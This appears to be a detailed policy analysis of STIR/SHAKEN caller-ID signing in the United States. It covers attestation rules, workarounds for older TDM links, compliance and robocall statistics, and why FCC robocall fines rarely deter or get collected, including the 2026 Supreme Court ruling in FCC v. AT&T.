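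A provider may also sign calls from people it has never checked. Many phone companies are resellers, which buy service wholesale and sell it under their own names. A reseller without network equipment on which to install signing has no duty to sign, so the wholesaler signs its calls. The standards allow "customer" to mean the reseller, so the wholesaler can truthfully attest that it knows its customer even if it has no idea who is calling. The reseller may itself have sold the service to another reseller.

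### Carrying the signature across older links

The simplest remedy is to replace the old TDM links with internet ones, which would also let companies retire old equipment. ATIS has published three methods for getting the signed information past TDM links that have not yet been replaced.

- The in-band method (2022 version) squeezes some of the information into the older signalling that accompanies the call. Each pair of directly connected companies must agree to trust what the other sends.
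- The shared-database method (2021) sends the token around the old link instead of through it. The company that is about to convert the call to TDM publishes the token to an online database, known as a call placement service. The databases copy the record to one another, and a later company on the route retrieves it by looking up the calling and called numbers.
- The agreed-database method (2024) works in a similar way, except that the companies on each side of a TDM link agree in advance which database to use. ATIS says the token arrives only if every company with a TDM link on the call's route uses this method.

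In April 2025 the FCC proposed to conclude that the in-band and shared-database methods were ready for use, and to require companies to adopt a method or upgrade to internet links. It had too little information to decide whether the agreed-database method was ready. Much of its evidence dated from late 2022 and early 2023, including a claim by TransNexus, which sells the shared-database method, that about 50 providers were using it. USTelecom, a trade association of phone companies, replied that the existing products were limited and proprietary.

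Cost estimates varied widely. TelcoBridges, an equipment maker, priced the necessary devices at $1,000 to $40,000 each, while USTelecom said one of its members might have to pay hundreds of millions of dollars. Both may be right, because a small carrier might need a single device and a large one might need new equipment at almost every old switch. GCI, an Alaskan carrier, said the in-band method would not work in remote parts of the state, where many local exchanges don't have SS7.

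The carriers also disagreed about whether an interim method was worth the trouble. NCTA argued in 2022 that a mandate would take away the incentive to upgrade to internet links. That seems doubtful, since under the FCC's plan a company could avoid the extra duty by upgrading. The Competitive Carriers Association opposed the proposed two-year deadline and asked the FCC to remove barriers to internet connections between carriers, according to TransNexus' *Comments on FCC proposed rules for non-IP SHAKEN*. One objection in TransNexus' *Reply comments on FCC proposed rules for non-IP SHAKEN* was that, if each provider could choose its own method, negotiations would continue until long after the internet transition was over. This objection is strong, because a carrier might have to support several methods at once to exchange calls with all the carriers it connects to.

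### The cryptographers' objections

The token is readable, so the shared databases would hold a record of who called whom and when. Adei and colleagues object that the databases store these records in plain text and copy them across the country. An employee at one database, or someone who broke into it, could see calling patterns nationwide. Any provider with a valid certificate could retrieve records of calls it had no part in, and no technical safeguard ensures that every copy is deleted when it expires. The records could also reveal a phone company's traffic and business partners to its competitors. Adei and colleagues add that an attacker could use the copying to flood the system, because every database must receive every record.

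The shared-database method exposes a call's details to every database operator, whereas an ordinary call exposes them to the companies that carry it. NTCA, which represents rural carriers, nonetheless told the FCC that the standard had dealt with the privacy risks and that the remaining ones were comparable to those on the ordinary phone network. ATIS had itself suggested that the agreed-database method might be preferable for security reasons.

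Adei and colleagues propose Sidecar, an alternative that also sends the information around the old link but encrypts it. It uses a cryptographic technique that lets a provider obtain a secret value based on a call's details without revealing those details to the server that helps compute it. Only companies on the call's route can find and read the record, and the database operators can't link it to a subscriber. The record becomes permanently unreadable after it expires, as long as at least one of the computers handling it follows the protocol. In the researchers' tests across several regions, the prototype added a fraction of a second to call setup. Sidecar is a research system, and phone companies would still have to agree to run it. It also wouldn't prevent a provider from giving a call a false A.

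Wang and colleagues propose an alternative, Caller ID Verification, that doesn't rely on the phone company to vouch for the number. When a call arrives, the receiving phone automatically sends a challenge to the number on the display, and only a phone that holds that number can answer. The challenge and response travel as altered caller IDs and keypad tones, which both old and new networks can carry, so the scheme needs no certificates. Wang and colleagues built working versions for landline, mobile and internet phones.

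This would catch the false attestations that signing misses, and it would work across borders without countries having to trust each other's Certification Authorities. But both phones need the software, and every check adds traffic. The check also tests whether the caller holds the number, which is a problem for a call centre that is entitled to show a client's number but can't answer calls to it. The design also assumes that the fraudster can't intercept calls.

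### The May 2026 proposals on attestation

In its May 2026 proposal on upstream checks, the FCC also proposed to write attestation levels A, B and C into its own rules instead of relying on the industry's standards, as it does now. A provider could claim to know a customer only if it had met the FCC's requirements for checking customers and upstream providers. It could treat a number as verified if it had itself assigned the number to the customer, or if the customer presented a delegate certificate, a digital credential from the company that assigned the number. A customer's general promise to use only its own numbers would no longer be enough.

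The FCC would also prohibit providers from knowingly setting an attestation level too high or too low, and from requiring customers to buy another product to get a higher level. The base fine for an improper attestation would be $1,000 per call, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

Resellers would have to choose the attestation level for their own users' calls, and the wholesale company would sign with that level. This would give the decision to the company that deals with the caller, but also to a kind of company that the FCC singled out in 2021 as a likely source of illegal robocalls. The wholesaler might have to sign an A that it could not check, and the current standards allow only an originating provider to give an A or a B. The FCC acknowledged both difficulties and asked for comments on them.

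### The May 2026 proposals on unsigned calls

Three further proposals concern calls that lose their signatures or never have one:

- A provider could not deliberately send a call over a link that drops signatures if it was able to use one that keeps them. The FCC rejected a similar ban in 2020 because signing was then at an early stage.
- Intermediate and terminating providers would have to block unsigned internet calls that display North American numbers. Emergency calls would be exempt, and so would gateway providers, because foreign companies may lawfully send them unsigned calls.
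- Every intermediate provider that receives a call over an older link and passes it on over an internet one would have to sign it. At present only the first intermediate provider must sign an unsigned call, and its signature disappears if the call meets another old link.

The duty to re-sign would raise the share of calls that arrive signed, but a company in the middle of a route can only give a C because it doesn't know the caller. In the worked example, many of the 45 unsigned calls would gain a signature, but the share carrying the originating provider's attestation would stay at 55%. The FCC regards a C as better than no signature, partly because it could help show where the old links are.

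The blocking rule would apply only to calls that arrive over an internet link, so an unsigned call could still get through on an old one. The FCC asked whether the rule might lead bad actors to give up internet links altogether. The ban on deliberately routing calls over old links is meant to address that risk, but it would require proof of intent. The FCC asked whether to drop that requirement.

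### The industry's replies

A week before the vote, ATIS supported the FCC's aims in its *Input to the Draft KYUP FNPRM* (2026) but complained that the draft contained "factual inaccuracies and mischaracterizations". ATIS had also told the agency in October 2025, during the argument over older links, that "standards are not a proxy for regulations". The FCC cited this warning but still considered the attestation levels suitable for a rule because the industry had widely adopted them. That is reasonable for the levels, but less so for the reseller proposal, which would change who may attest.

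The Voice on the Net (VON) Coalition, whose members provide internet calling, accepted much of the plan. In its August comments, VON (2026) supported writing the attestation standards into the rules and letting both resellers and originating providers sign calls. It opposed handing enforcement to STI-GA because it considered enforcement the government's job. It also wanted any duty to block unsigned calls to wait until the industry had finished moving to internet networks.

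INCOMPAS (2026), which represents competitive carriers, had similarly argued in January, in response to the FCC's separate proposal on caller identity, that the remaining TDM links undermined signing and that carriers first needed internet connections with one another. In the worked example, improving the links raised the share of signed calls far more than perfect signing at the start did, which supports the point about links. But waiting for the full transition could mean a long delay. When the Cloud Communications Alliance and others asked the FCC in April 2025 to seek comment on a deadline for every network to convert, the agency replied that this was outside the scope of that proceeding.

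## How far operators complied, and whether the calls fell

Registration with the FCC has grown quickly, and by August 2026 a little over half of calls arrived signed. Scam robocalls and complaints about unwanted calls still rose in 2025. A phone company can register without signing any calls, and fraud can continue even if it signs every call, so registered providers, signed calls and harm to the people called need to be counted separately.

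### Providers on the registers

The FCC counted 10,872 providers in the Robocall Mitigation Database on 21 April 2026. STI-GA counted about 1,900 providers in the signing system at the end of 2025, or about one for every six in the database.

That ratio understates compliance, because the database includes foreign companies and resellers that have no duty to sign, and some companies file more than once through affiliates. But a filing is weak evidence of compliance. In December 2024 the FCC ordered 2,411 providers to correct their filings or explain why it should not remove them from the database. STI-GA and iconectiv compared the FCC's list with their own and found only 52 companies that might lose their authority to sign. Most of the companies with faulty filings had apparently never joined the signing system.

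Providers authorized to sign calls do not necessarily sign them. TransNexus counts the providers whose signatures appear on calls to its customers. It counted 997 in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2024* (2024) and 1,557 in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026), an increase of 56% in fifteen months. The count misses providers whose calls never reach a TransNexus customer, so some of the remaining few hundred authorized providers may be signing too.

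### Calls that arrive signed

The share of calls that arrive signed did not move in step with the number of signers. It was 42.3% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from April 2026* (2026), slightly lower than in March. It reached 54.3% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) and 54.8% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), the highest in more than five years of monthly counts. The March and June rows below are calculated by subtracting the change TransNexus reported for the following month from that month's share.

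| Month | Calls that arrived signed | Calls that arrived with an A |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 38% | 25.7% |
| March 2026 | 42.7% | 27.7% |
| April 2026 | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| June 2026 | 48.8% | 30.8% |
| July 2026 | 54.3% | 33.7% |
| August 2026 | 54.8% | 33.8% |

So only a third of calls arrive with the originating provider's full assurance about the number. The A, B and C shares for August add up to 47.5%, about seven points short of the total, and TransNexus does not explain the difference.

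It also doesn't explain the 12-point jump between April and July. The number of providers it saw signing rose by only 1.8% in July, so new signers probably don't account for the jump unless a few of them were very large. A and B levels, which come from originating providers, account for 8.6 points of the rise, and C for only 1.6. More of the original signatures may be surviving transit because some busy routes have moved to internet links, or the sample may have changed.

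The sample changes over time. It consists of calls that TransNexus's customers, which are companies that have bought signing or robocall-prevention software, receive from other providers. TransNexus described the customers as "well over a hundred" providers in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* and as "hundreds" two months later. The monthly figures therefore describe a shifting group of phone companies, not a random sample of American calls.

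Among TransNexus's customers, the share had reached a bare majority of traffic by July 2026, five years and a month after the first deadline. It may not stay there, since it fell eleven points in the year to September 2025.

STI-GA wrote in its report on 2025 that the percentage of calls signed "continues to increase", but gave no figure. That seems to conflict with TransNexus's count for most of the year, though both could be right if STI-GA meant calls signed at the start of the route, because TransNexus counts only signatures that remain at the end.

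### The largest carriers and everyone else

Transaction Network Services (TNS) analyses traffic for more than 150 phone companies, which have nearly 300 million subscribers in total. TNS (2026) found that 85% of the traffic between the seven largest carriers (AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Lumen, T-Mobile, UScellular and Verizon) carried a verified signature in 2025, and 93% of that signed traffic was at level A. Between smaller carriers, 17.5% of traffic carried a verified signature. In the first half of 2026, the share was about 85% between the seven largest carriers and about 20% between smaller ones (TNS, 2026).

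The largest carriers have been at that level for some time. The *TNS 2024 Robocall Investigation Report* (2024), a summary published by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, gave the same 85% for 2023. The first deadline seems to have brought these companies to that level within about two years, and then progress stopped.

Some small carriers don't sign their calls, but signatures are also lost between carriers. In 2023, only 17% of calls from the seven largest carriers to smaller ones arrived with a signature, although the seven signed most of the calls they sent to one another. The older links between the two groups probably account for most of the loss. According to TransNexus, INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance complained to the FCC about the commercial effect, because the largest carriers can pass on signed information while smaller providers can't give their customers the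 same protection.

Old links may not be the only cause, though. TNS found that only 35% of the largest carriers' VoIP calls passed the signing checks, compared with 85% of their wireless and landline calls. Among smaller carriers the figures were 13% and 21%. VoIP calls start on IP networks, which STIR/SHAKEN was built for, so many of them must either cross an old link or never be signed. TNS doesn't separate the two.

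The two firms' figures are roughly compatible. If half the calls in a sample came from traffic signed at 85% and half from traffic signed at 20%, 52.5% of them would be signed, which is close to TransNexus's figures for the summer of 2026. This is only a rough check because it ignores calls between large and small carriers.

Both firms also sell remedies. TransNexus sells signing software, and TNS sells the call analytics it recommends as a supplement to signing. Each has a commercial reason to publish figures that make the problem look unsolved. The FCC provides little independent check, because its own proposals quote TransNexus on signing rates and TNS on invalid numbers. The agency sent Congress its second three-yearly report on signing in December 2025. In May 2026 it cited that report to support a more modest point, that signing helps with traceback and gives blocking software information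 to use.

### Robocalls, complaints and losses

*Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) reproduces monthly robocall figures since 2019 from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. Calls averaged 2.56 billion a month in 2025, the highest since 2019, after three years of increases. The paper also reports 4.1 billion robocalls for December 2025, so the two figures can't cover the same kinds of call. The lower one probably counts only scam and telemarketing robocalls, which rose by 15.6% in 2025.

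Counts of all robocalls show the opposite trend. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated 125.2 million a day in January 2026, down 18% from a year earlier, according to Briefly's *Robocalls drop month-over-month and year-over-year in January* (2026). At that rate, the yearly total would be about 46 billion, near the top of the range that private firms estimated for 2018. Part of the drop between December and January was in calls that people want. Payment reminders fell by 11%, and scam and unwanted telemarketing calls fell by 4%.

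The FTC received more than 2.6 million Do Not Call complaints in fiscal 2025, up from 2.09 million the year before but well below the 2017 peak. Robocalls accounted for 61.2% of them, up from 52.7% in 2024, so robocall complaints rose by more than 40%.

People reported losing $1.1 billion to fraud by phone call in 2025, according to FTC figures that Altwlkany and colleagues cite. The median loss rose from $1,400 in 2022 to $1,835 in 2025. The FBI recorded losses of $20.9 billion in 2025, up from $16.6 billion in 2024, but its total covers every kind of internet crime, so it is a poor measure of phone fraud.

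The FCC's complaint figures stop at 2024. The agency sorts complaints by the part of the law that the caller may have broken. One complaint can appear in three of the rows below, so the sum of a column overstates the number of complaints. In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* gives a five-year total of 906,622 complaints, but that total is the sum of all the rows and counts some complaints two or three times.

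| Type of complaint | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robocalls and junk faxes | 38,657 | 46,189 | 39,436 | 31,042 | 33,137 |
| Do Not Call | 92,043 | 97,677 | 70,753 | 57,917 | 73,028 |
| Technical standards | 27,937 | 28,744 | 19,532 | 14,715 | 24,459 |
| Malicious spoofing | 53,763 | 57,075 | 39,744 | 31,594 | 29,180 |

### What these counts miss

People complain only if they notice a call, mind it, and know where to report it. Better blocking can reduce complaints even if callers dial as much as before, and news coverage of a scam can increase them with no change in the calls. Complaints about spoofing are especially unreliable because the person called usually can't tell whether the number was false. Estimates of call volume are flawed in a different way because they count legitimate calls, such as a clinic's appointment reminders, together with scams,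 such as fake tax demands.

The complaint figures are also nearly useless for showing whether fraudsters have moved from calls to texts. The FCC treats a text to a mobile phone as a call under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, and the spoofing ban covers texts too, so a fraudster who switched could still generate the same types of complaints.

The FTC's figures are more helpful because the agency asks how the fraudster first made contact. In 2025 phone calls were the third most common method, at 17% of reports, behind texts and email, but the median loss by phone was much higher than the $1,000 median for texts. These figures cover only one year, so showing a shift over time would require the same figures for earlier years. Since September 2024 the FCC has required mobile carriers to block texts that claim to come from invalid or unused numbers.

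Fraud can move toward calls as well as away from them. Altwlkany and colleagues cite a report by the broadcaster ABS-CBN that text scams in the Philippines decreased in 2025 while scam calls rose by 78% in the third quarter. Many frauds also use more than one channel. In Japan, victims typically receive an international phone call and then move to a video chat on the messaging app Line, so statisticians have to choose which channel to count the fraud under.

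### A comparison of 65 countries

The same study, published in June 2026, compared countries directly. Its authors work for Infobip, which sells calling and messaging services and supplied the phone numbers. They set up a honeypot, a stock of numbers that they never advertised or used to call anyone, so that nearly every incoming call would be unwanted. On an average day it held about 12,000 American numbers and 102,000 from other countries. The honeypot ran from June 2025 to February 2026, apart from eleven weeks in the summer and ten days in November.

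In one mode, the honeypot rejected every call and logged the time, the number called and the number displayed. In the other, it answered, warned callers in their own language that it was recording, and recorded anyone who stayed on the line for more than five seconds.

Excluding calls from numbers that called only once, the first mode recorded 8.7 million rejected calls, 95% of them to American numbers. That is 692.6 calls per American number and 4.25 per number elsewhere, a ratio of about 160 to one.

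The direction of this result is hard to doubt, but the size of the gap is much less certain. The calls reached more than 240,000 different American numbers, but the honeypot held only about 12,000 at a time, so its American numbers must have been replaced many times. A number that recently belonged to someone else gets calls meant for its previous holder, some of which are lawful. Fewer than 10,000 numbers outside the US received any of the calls the researchers kept, but those numbers averaged 44.8 calls each, compared with 34.6 for the American numbers that received any.

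The researchers couldn't listen to the calls they rejected, so they don't know how many were robocalls or how many were fraudulent. When they started answering calls, the volume sometimes fell to a tenth of its previous level, which suggests that the callers' software recognised the recorded warning and stopped calling those numbers. About three-quarters of the American recordings contained no speech.

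The study offers only indirect evidence on whether signing works. The US required signing before Canada did and still gets far more unwanted calls than anywhere else in the sample, but it may well have been the worst affected before the rule, and nine months of data can't show a change. Altwlkany and colleagues conclude that signing has "frankly, not been effective", mainly because callers can get round it with foreign calls and older links, but they did not test this with their data. About 90% of the calls displayed a number from the same country as the person called. They take this as strong evidence of spoofing, but a fraudster who rented a local number would produce the same pattern.

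### Signing, blocking or enforcement

Complaints to the FCC about malicious spoofing halved between 2021 and 2024, and they kept falling in 2024 while every other category rose. Call signing may explain the fall, because it is meant to expose false numbers and large providers had to start using it in mid-2021.

Most of that fall probably had a cause other than signing. Between 2021 and 2023, spoofing complaints dropped by 45% and Do Not Call complaints dropped by 41%, although signing doesn't stop telemarketers who call from genuine numbers. The same cause probably reduced both. Signing may explain the difference in 2024, when spoofing complaints fell by 8% and Do Not Call complaints rose by 26%. This is a small effect, and the number of spoofing complaints depends on people's guesses about the caller's number.

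Even a real fall in spoofing may not reduce bad calls, because callers can switch to genuine numbers. NCLC had pointed to rented numbers, and the FCC (2025) said in December that bad actors were using VoIP providers with access to phone numbers to get around signing and traceback. TNS estimated that more than 15% of the calls it tagged as spam in 2025 were linked to SIM farms, which are banks of real SIM cards that an operator controls remotely, often to make foreign calls look local. A carrier may be able to sign such a call truthfully. Scam and telemarketing robocalls rose through 2023, 2024 and 2025, when the later signing deadlines took effect, and it is difficult to find any deadline after which they clearly dropped.

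The effect of blocking is harder to judge. The FCC gave carriers more freedom to block calls in 2019 and again in 2020, according to the list of orders on STI-GA's *Federal Legislation* page, so blocking and signing spread at about the same time. Counts of calls received may also leave out calls that the network blocked. Blocking could therefore have protected many people even as attempted calls increased, and none of the figures above would show it.

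The strongest evidence that enforcement reduces robocalls is still the drop that followed the Justice Department's suits against gateway carriers in January 2020, but the pandemic makes it hard to tell how much of that drop the suits caused. Later action against callers was sparse. In 2024 the FCC issued one forfeiture order, its formal finding that someone owes a fine, for illegal or spoofed robocalls. That order alone is unlikely to have changed the national trend, though the FTC and the states were also bringing cases.

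It is hard to tell whether signing reduced illegal calls, partly because the FCC at first addressed an easier question. Its 2022 review for Congress concluded that signing was effective at authenticating caller ID, according to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*. For the 2025 review, the agency asked whether it should also consider the effect on illegally spoofed calls, or on illegal robocalls in general, according to the law firm Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025). The jump in signing since April 2026 is also too recent for any annual figures on complaints or losses to reflect it.

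### The case for signing when volume does not fall

Signatures can help blocking software sort calls even if the number of robocalls stays the same. In TransNexus's August figures, 1.6% of calls with an A were robocalls, against 3.8% with a B and 7.8% with a C. TNS found that 17% of confirmed spoofed calls carried an A in the first half of 2026. That is too many for a label that is supposed to rule out spoofing, but it is about half the share of all calls that carry an A in TransNexus's sample.

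The terminating provider may learn more from the signer's name than from the attestation level. Each month TransNexus picks the ten providers with the highest proportion of robocalls among the calls they sign. Each month's ten gave an A to 98.6% of their calls in July and 71% in August, so an A from one of them is weak evidence that a call is legitimate. But the signature also identifies the company, and the terminating provider can judge it on its past calls. ZipDX urged the FCC to have terminating providers do this.

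The other use of a signature is in traceback, where it can spare investigators from following a call's route back company by company. STI-GA says that signing makes traceback faster, though it gives no times. The claim is plausible, and if a small number of companies carry most illegal calls, finding them sooner is useful even before anyone acts on the information or call volume falls.

Much of this benefit may still be to come. The VON Coalition's *Comments of the Voice on the Net Coalition* (2025) supported signing as one tool among many and suggested streamlining traceback by starting with the provider that signed the call, which suggests that investigators did not yet do this routinely. STI-GA and the Industry Traceback Group, the private body that traces suspect calls, began meeting regularly only in 2025.

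## What operators earn from bad traffic, and what fines cost them

A phone company earns money from a scam call as it does from any other call, by charging for time on its network. The harm usually falls on another company's customer, so the company best placed to refuse the traffic loses revenue by doing so and gains almost nothing from the fraud it prevents. Fines are meant to change that incentive, but in the robocall cases they have mostly failed to because hardly anyone has paid them.

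### What a bad call earns

Half a century ago, a long-distance call within the US cost 25 to 50 cents a minute, and phone companies rounded each call up to the next full minute. Wholesale rates for calls to American mobile phones are now below one cent a minute, according to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025). Providers competing for customers also began billing in six-second steps. A recorded message that someone hangs up on after six seconds now costs the caller less than a tenth of a cent.

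These prices led to what the FCC calls a cottage industry of VoIP companies specialising in "dialer traffic". Their margins are thin, so they need a lot of calls, and they often operate with few staff, rented servers, online sign-ups and virtual offices. David Frankel, the head of ZipDX, told a Senate committee in 2019 about firms of "a few dozen people or perhaps just one or two" that mix robocalls into their other business. Intermediate providers, which carry calls in the middle of the route, instead discourage very short calls because they bring in little money and use capacity that could carry more profitable traffic.

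Much of this account rests on a 2020 affidavit by Joshua Bercu of USTelecom, whose larger members have a reason to blame small VoIP firms. The Industry Traceback Group, which USTelecom runs, does not record which sources of robocalls are VoIP companies. But the FCC's own experience of tracing calls is consistent with his account. Small firms also keep appearing, and the group identified 270 new providers in 2023 and 275 in 2024.

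Phone companies earn little from robocalls compared with the harm the calls do. Altwlkany and colleagues reported 2.56 billion robocalls a month for 2025, or about 31 billion a year. The companies that carried them would have earned at most $31 million in total at a tenth of a cent per call, and at most $310 million at a full cent. People reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud that year. The comparison is rough, because live callers caused some of those losses and many victims never report theirs, but it suggests that refusing the traffic would cost the industry less than it would save the public. No single company has much reason to refuse first, because the caller can take the traffic to a competitor the same day.

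### Why one company's signing is worth little

Call signing has a similar problem. A signature helps only if the company at the other end checks it, so the benefit to the first companies that sign is small. Suppose that a fifth of providers, all the same size, sign outgoing calls and check incoming ones, and that their customers call one another at random. The share of calls with a participating company at both ends is

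0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04,

or 4%. It rises to 25% when half the providers take part and to 81% when nine in ten do. That is before any signatures disappear on the way. The early adopters pay the whole cost of their equipment for a small part of the eventual benefit, and their customers may not notice any difference. Nor can a terminating provider treat a missing signature as suspicious while about half of all calls, most of them honest, arrive without one.

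A common deadline solves much of this, because no company has to risk going first, but it doesn't change how much providers earn from bad traffic. A provider that obeys the signing rule can keep selling to the same callers. It may even have a reason to give their calls an A-level attestation, since customers prefer calls that get through. In its May 2026 proposal, the FCC conceded that its measures are "only as effective as the voice service providers that implement them".

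### When a fine deters

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F × c > g,

where p is the chance that the regulator catches and fines it, F is the fine, c is the share of the fine that the government actually collects, and g is the profit from the bad traffic. Because the terms on the left multiply, a very large fine does nothing if either of the others is close to zero.

Rising Eagle, a Texas company run by John Spiller and Jakob Mears, made 1,047,677,198 robocalls between 2 January and 14 May 2019 for clients that sold short-term health insurance. The recorded message offered plans from well-known insurers such as Cigna and Blue Cross, with which the company had no connection. The FCC fined the two men and their companies $225 million, and explained the amount again when it refused to reconsider the fine in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023). The fine comes to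 about 21.5 cents per call.

The FCC instead based the fine on 150,000 calls that its staff could prove were spoofed. They found 60 displayed numbers that belonged to other people or to nobody, and counted the first 2,500 calls from each. The agency charged $1,000 a call and added $75 million for the seriousness and extent of the harm. The law allowed up to $10,000 a violation, so the FCC could have asked for far more. A caller who doubled the calls from those 60 numbers would have faced the same base fine, which weakens the deterrent for someone already breaking the law on a large scale.

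Published figures for the share collected, c, are confused. In March 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* compared the fines that the FCC and the FTC had won with the money that had come in. *Report Says Most Robocall-Related Fines Are Not Being Paid*, from *In Compliance Magazine*, attributed $1.5 billion in penalties since 2004 to the FCC, and the collection of $121 million of it, about 8%, to the FTC. Both figures are for the FTC's own cases, since it does not collect the FCC's fines. The *Journal* reported that the FCC had collected far less, $6,790 of the $208 million in fines it had won since 2015, or about 0.003%.

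The 8% rate is therefore generous for an FCC fine like Rising Eagle's. The table shows the fine's cost per call at each rate, first if the FCC were certain to catch the caller and then if it caught one such campaign in ten, which is only an illustrative figure.

| Share of the fine collected | Cost per call if caught for certain | Cost per call if caught one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 21.5 cents | 2.1 cents |
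| 8% (FTC's record to 2019) | 1.7 cents | 0.17 cents |
| 0.003% (FCC's record to 2019) | 0.0007 cents | 0.00007 cents |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The companies that carried the calls would have earned less than 0.1 cents in revenue for a six-second call and less than one cent for a full minute, and their profit must have been smaller. Rising Eagle had to pay that sum to place each call, so its clients must have paid it more than that per call, or it would have lost money. How much more is hard to say. If the government collected the whole fine, even a one-in-ten chance of being caught would have outweighed anything a carrier earned from these calls. If it collected 8%, a one-in-ten chance would still outweigh the revenue from a six-second call, but not from a one-minute call. At the FCC's own collection rate, the fine would not outweigh the revenue even if a carrier were certain to be caught.

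The real chance of a fine is probably well below one in ten. Commsrisk's *FCC Withheld Data from 2024 Robocall Report to US Government* quotes the agency's annual reports, which show two forfeiture orders for illegal or spoofed robocalls in 2020, two in 2021, none in 2022 and three in 2023. A single order in 2024 brings the total to eight in five years. The Industry Traceback Group began 3,606 tracebacks in 2024 alone. One in 3,606 is too low an estimate of p, though, because many of these tracebacks may have led to the same callers and an order can follow a traceback by years.

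Eric Priezkalns, who runs Commsrisk, argues that tracing calls and making companies buy technology can't deter criminals who know nobody will punish them. He is right about the FCC's fines, but his argument is weaker when applied to American enforcement as a whole, because the Justice Department, the FTC and the states have other penalties, including court orders that put a company out of business.

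### From proposed fine to civil trial

An FCC fine goes through several steps before anyone has to pay it. The dates below are those of the Rising Eagle case.

1. **Investigation.** In September 2018 the Industry Traceback Group told the FCC that about 23.6 million health insurance robocalls a day were crossing the networks of the four largest mobile carriers.
2. **Notice of apparent liability.** The FCC sets out the violations it suspects and proposes a fine. It did so on 10 June 2020, almost thirteen months after the last call in the case.
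3. **Written response.** The accused can argue that the fine is wrong or too high. Rising Eagle replied on 24 August 2020.
4. **Forfeiture order.** The FCC decides whether the party is liable and for how much. It confirmed the full $225 million on 17 March 2021.
5. **Reconsideration.** This step is optional. Rising Eagle asked for it on 19 April 2021, and the FCC took more than two years to refuse, in June 2023.
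6. **Referral.** If the party doesn't pay, the FCC passes the case to the Justice Department. It did so on 15 June 2023.
7. **Civil suit.** The department may sue within five years of the order, but it doesn't have to. If it sues, the defendant can have a jury trial.

The calls lasted four and a half months, and the referral came four years and a month after they ended. In October 2019 Spiller and Mears registered a new entity in the Cayman Islands, and in January 2020 they made it the manager of the Texas company that had placed the calls. They dissolved the Texas company the following month, before the FCC had proposed a fine. The company filed for bankruptcy in January 2021 and listed no assets. The FCC refused to treat the bankruptcy as proof that nobody could pay, because it had also named the two men and six other companies. It had reviewed one bank account and one PayPal account belonging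 to the Texas company, but none of Spiller's personal accounts.

Neither the FCC nor the Justice Department collected any fine in 2024 for violations of section 227, the part of the Communications Act that covers robocalls and spoofing. The FCC has referred ten cases since 2018.

| Main party | Year of forfeiture order | Referred to the Justice Department |
|---|---|---|
| Adrian Abramovich | 2018 | 10 August 2018 |
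| Philip Roesel | 2018 | 14 December 2018 |
| Affordable Enterprises of Arizona | 2020 | 23 February 2021 |
| Scott Rhodes | 2021 | 26 March 2021 |
| Kenneth Moser | 2020 | 17 March 2023 |
| John Spiller and Jakob Mears (Rising Eagle) | 2021 | 15 June 2023 |
| John Burkman and Jacob Wohl | 2023 | 24 July 2023 |
| Sumco Panama and associated companies | 2023 | 21 September 2023 |
| Thomas Dorsher | 2023 | 21 November 2023 |
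| Steve Kramer | 2024 | 3 December 2024 |

Eight of these orders date from 2020 to 2024. The FCC issued exactly eight under this statute in those years, so every one ended in a referral for non-payment.

The Justice Department sued to collect at least one fine, from Scott Rhodes, a white supremacist in Montana who had sent thousands of racist robocalls (Law360, *DOJ Sues To Collect FCC's $9.9M Fine From Racist Robocaller*). FCC fines are paid to the US Treasury, according to the complaint (available on Docket Alarm), so even a successful suit would not compensate the people called. The five-year limit on suing, counted from the original orders, has now passed for the Abramovich, Roesel, Affordable, Moser and Rising Eagle cases. Unless the department sued in time, or a later FCC decision restarted the five-year period, nobody can now compel payment of those fines.

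### What the Supreme Court decided

On 4 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the FCC, eight votes to one, in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc*. The case was about location data, but it involved the same kind of forfeiture order that the FCC uses in robocall cases. The FCC had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Both companies paid, then argued in court that the FCC had violated the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees a jury trial in most civil cases over money. One federal appeals court agreed with AT&T, and another rejected Verizon's case.

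The FCC won because its forfeiture orders have so little legal force. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that such an order creates no obligation to pay. Its only legal effect is to allow the Justice Department to sue. In that suit, the department must prove the whole case again, on both the law and the facts, and the FCC's findings carry no special weight. The FCC cannot seize assets or place a claim on property. Unpaid fines accrue no interest, and the law sets no penalty for ignoring them. Until a court orders payment, the FCC may not hold an unpaid fine against the company in its other proceedings.

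This distinguished the FCC from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court had struck down fines that the SEC imposed through its own hearings. The SEC could collect these fines from a person's wages or tax refund without a jury deciding whether the person had broken the law.

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with this reading of the law for future cases but thought it unfair to the two carriers. He noted that the FCC's orders had told them payment "shall be made" within thirty days, and that several courts, including the one in the Rhodes case, had refused to let defendants in collection suits challenge the FCC's view of the law. According to the carriers, no carrier had ever received a jury trial in such a suit. The majority left open whether AT&T and Verizon could get their money back another way.

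### Whether refusing to pay is now the better choice

Refusing to pay a fine looks attractive on paper because the company owes no interest while it waits, and the Justice Department may never sue. Even if the department does sue, the company gains from the delay. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a $10 million fine paid five years late costs the equivalent of about $7.8 million paid on time. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) suggested that companies may become more willing to refuse, and that the department might decline some cases because of limited resources or other priorities. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Opinion on FCC Penalties Elevates the Importance of DOJ's Enforcement* noted that the department had not issued a formal policy on such cases since the ruling.

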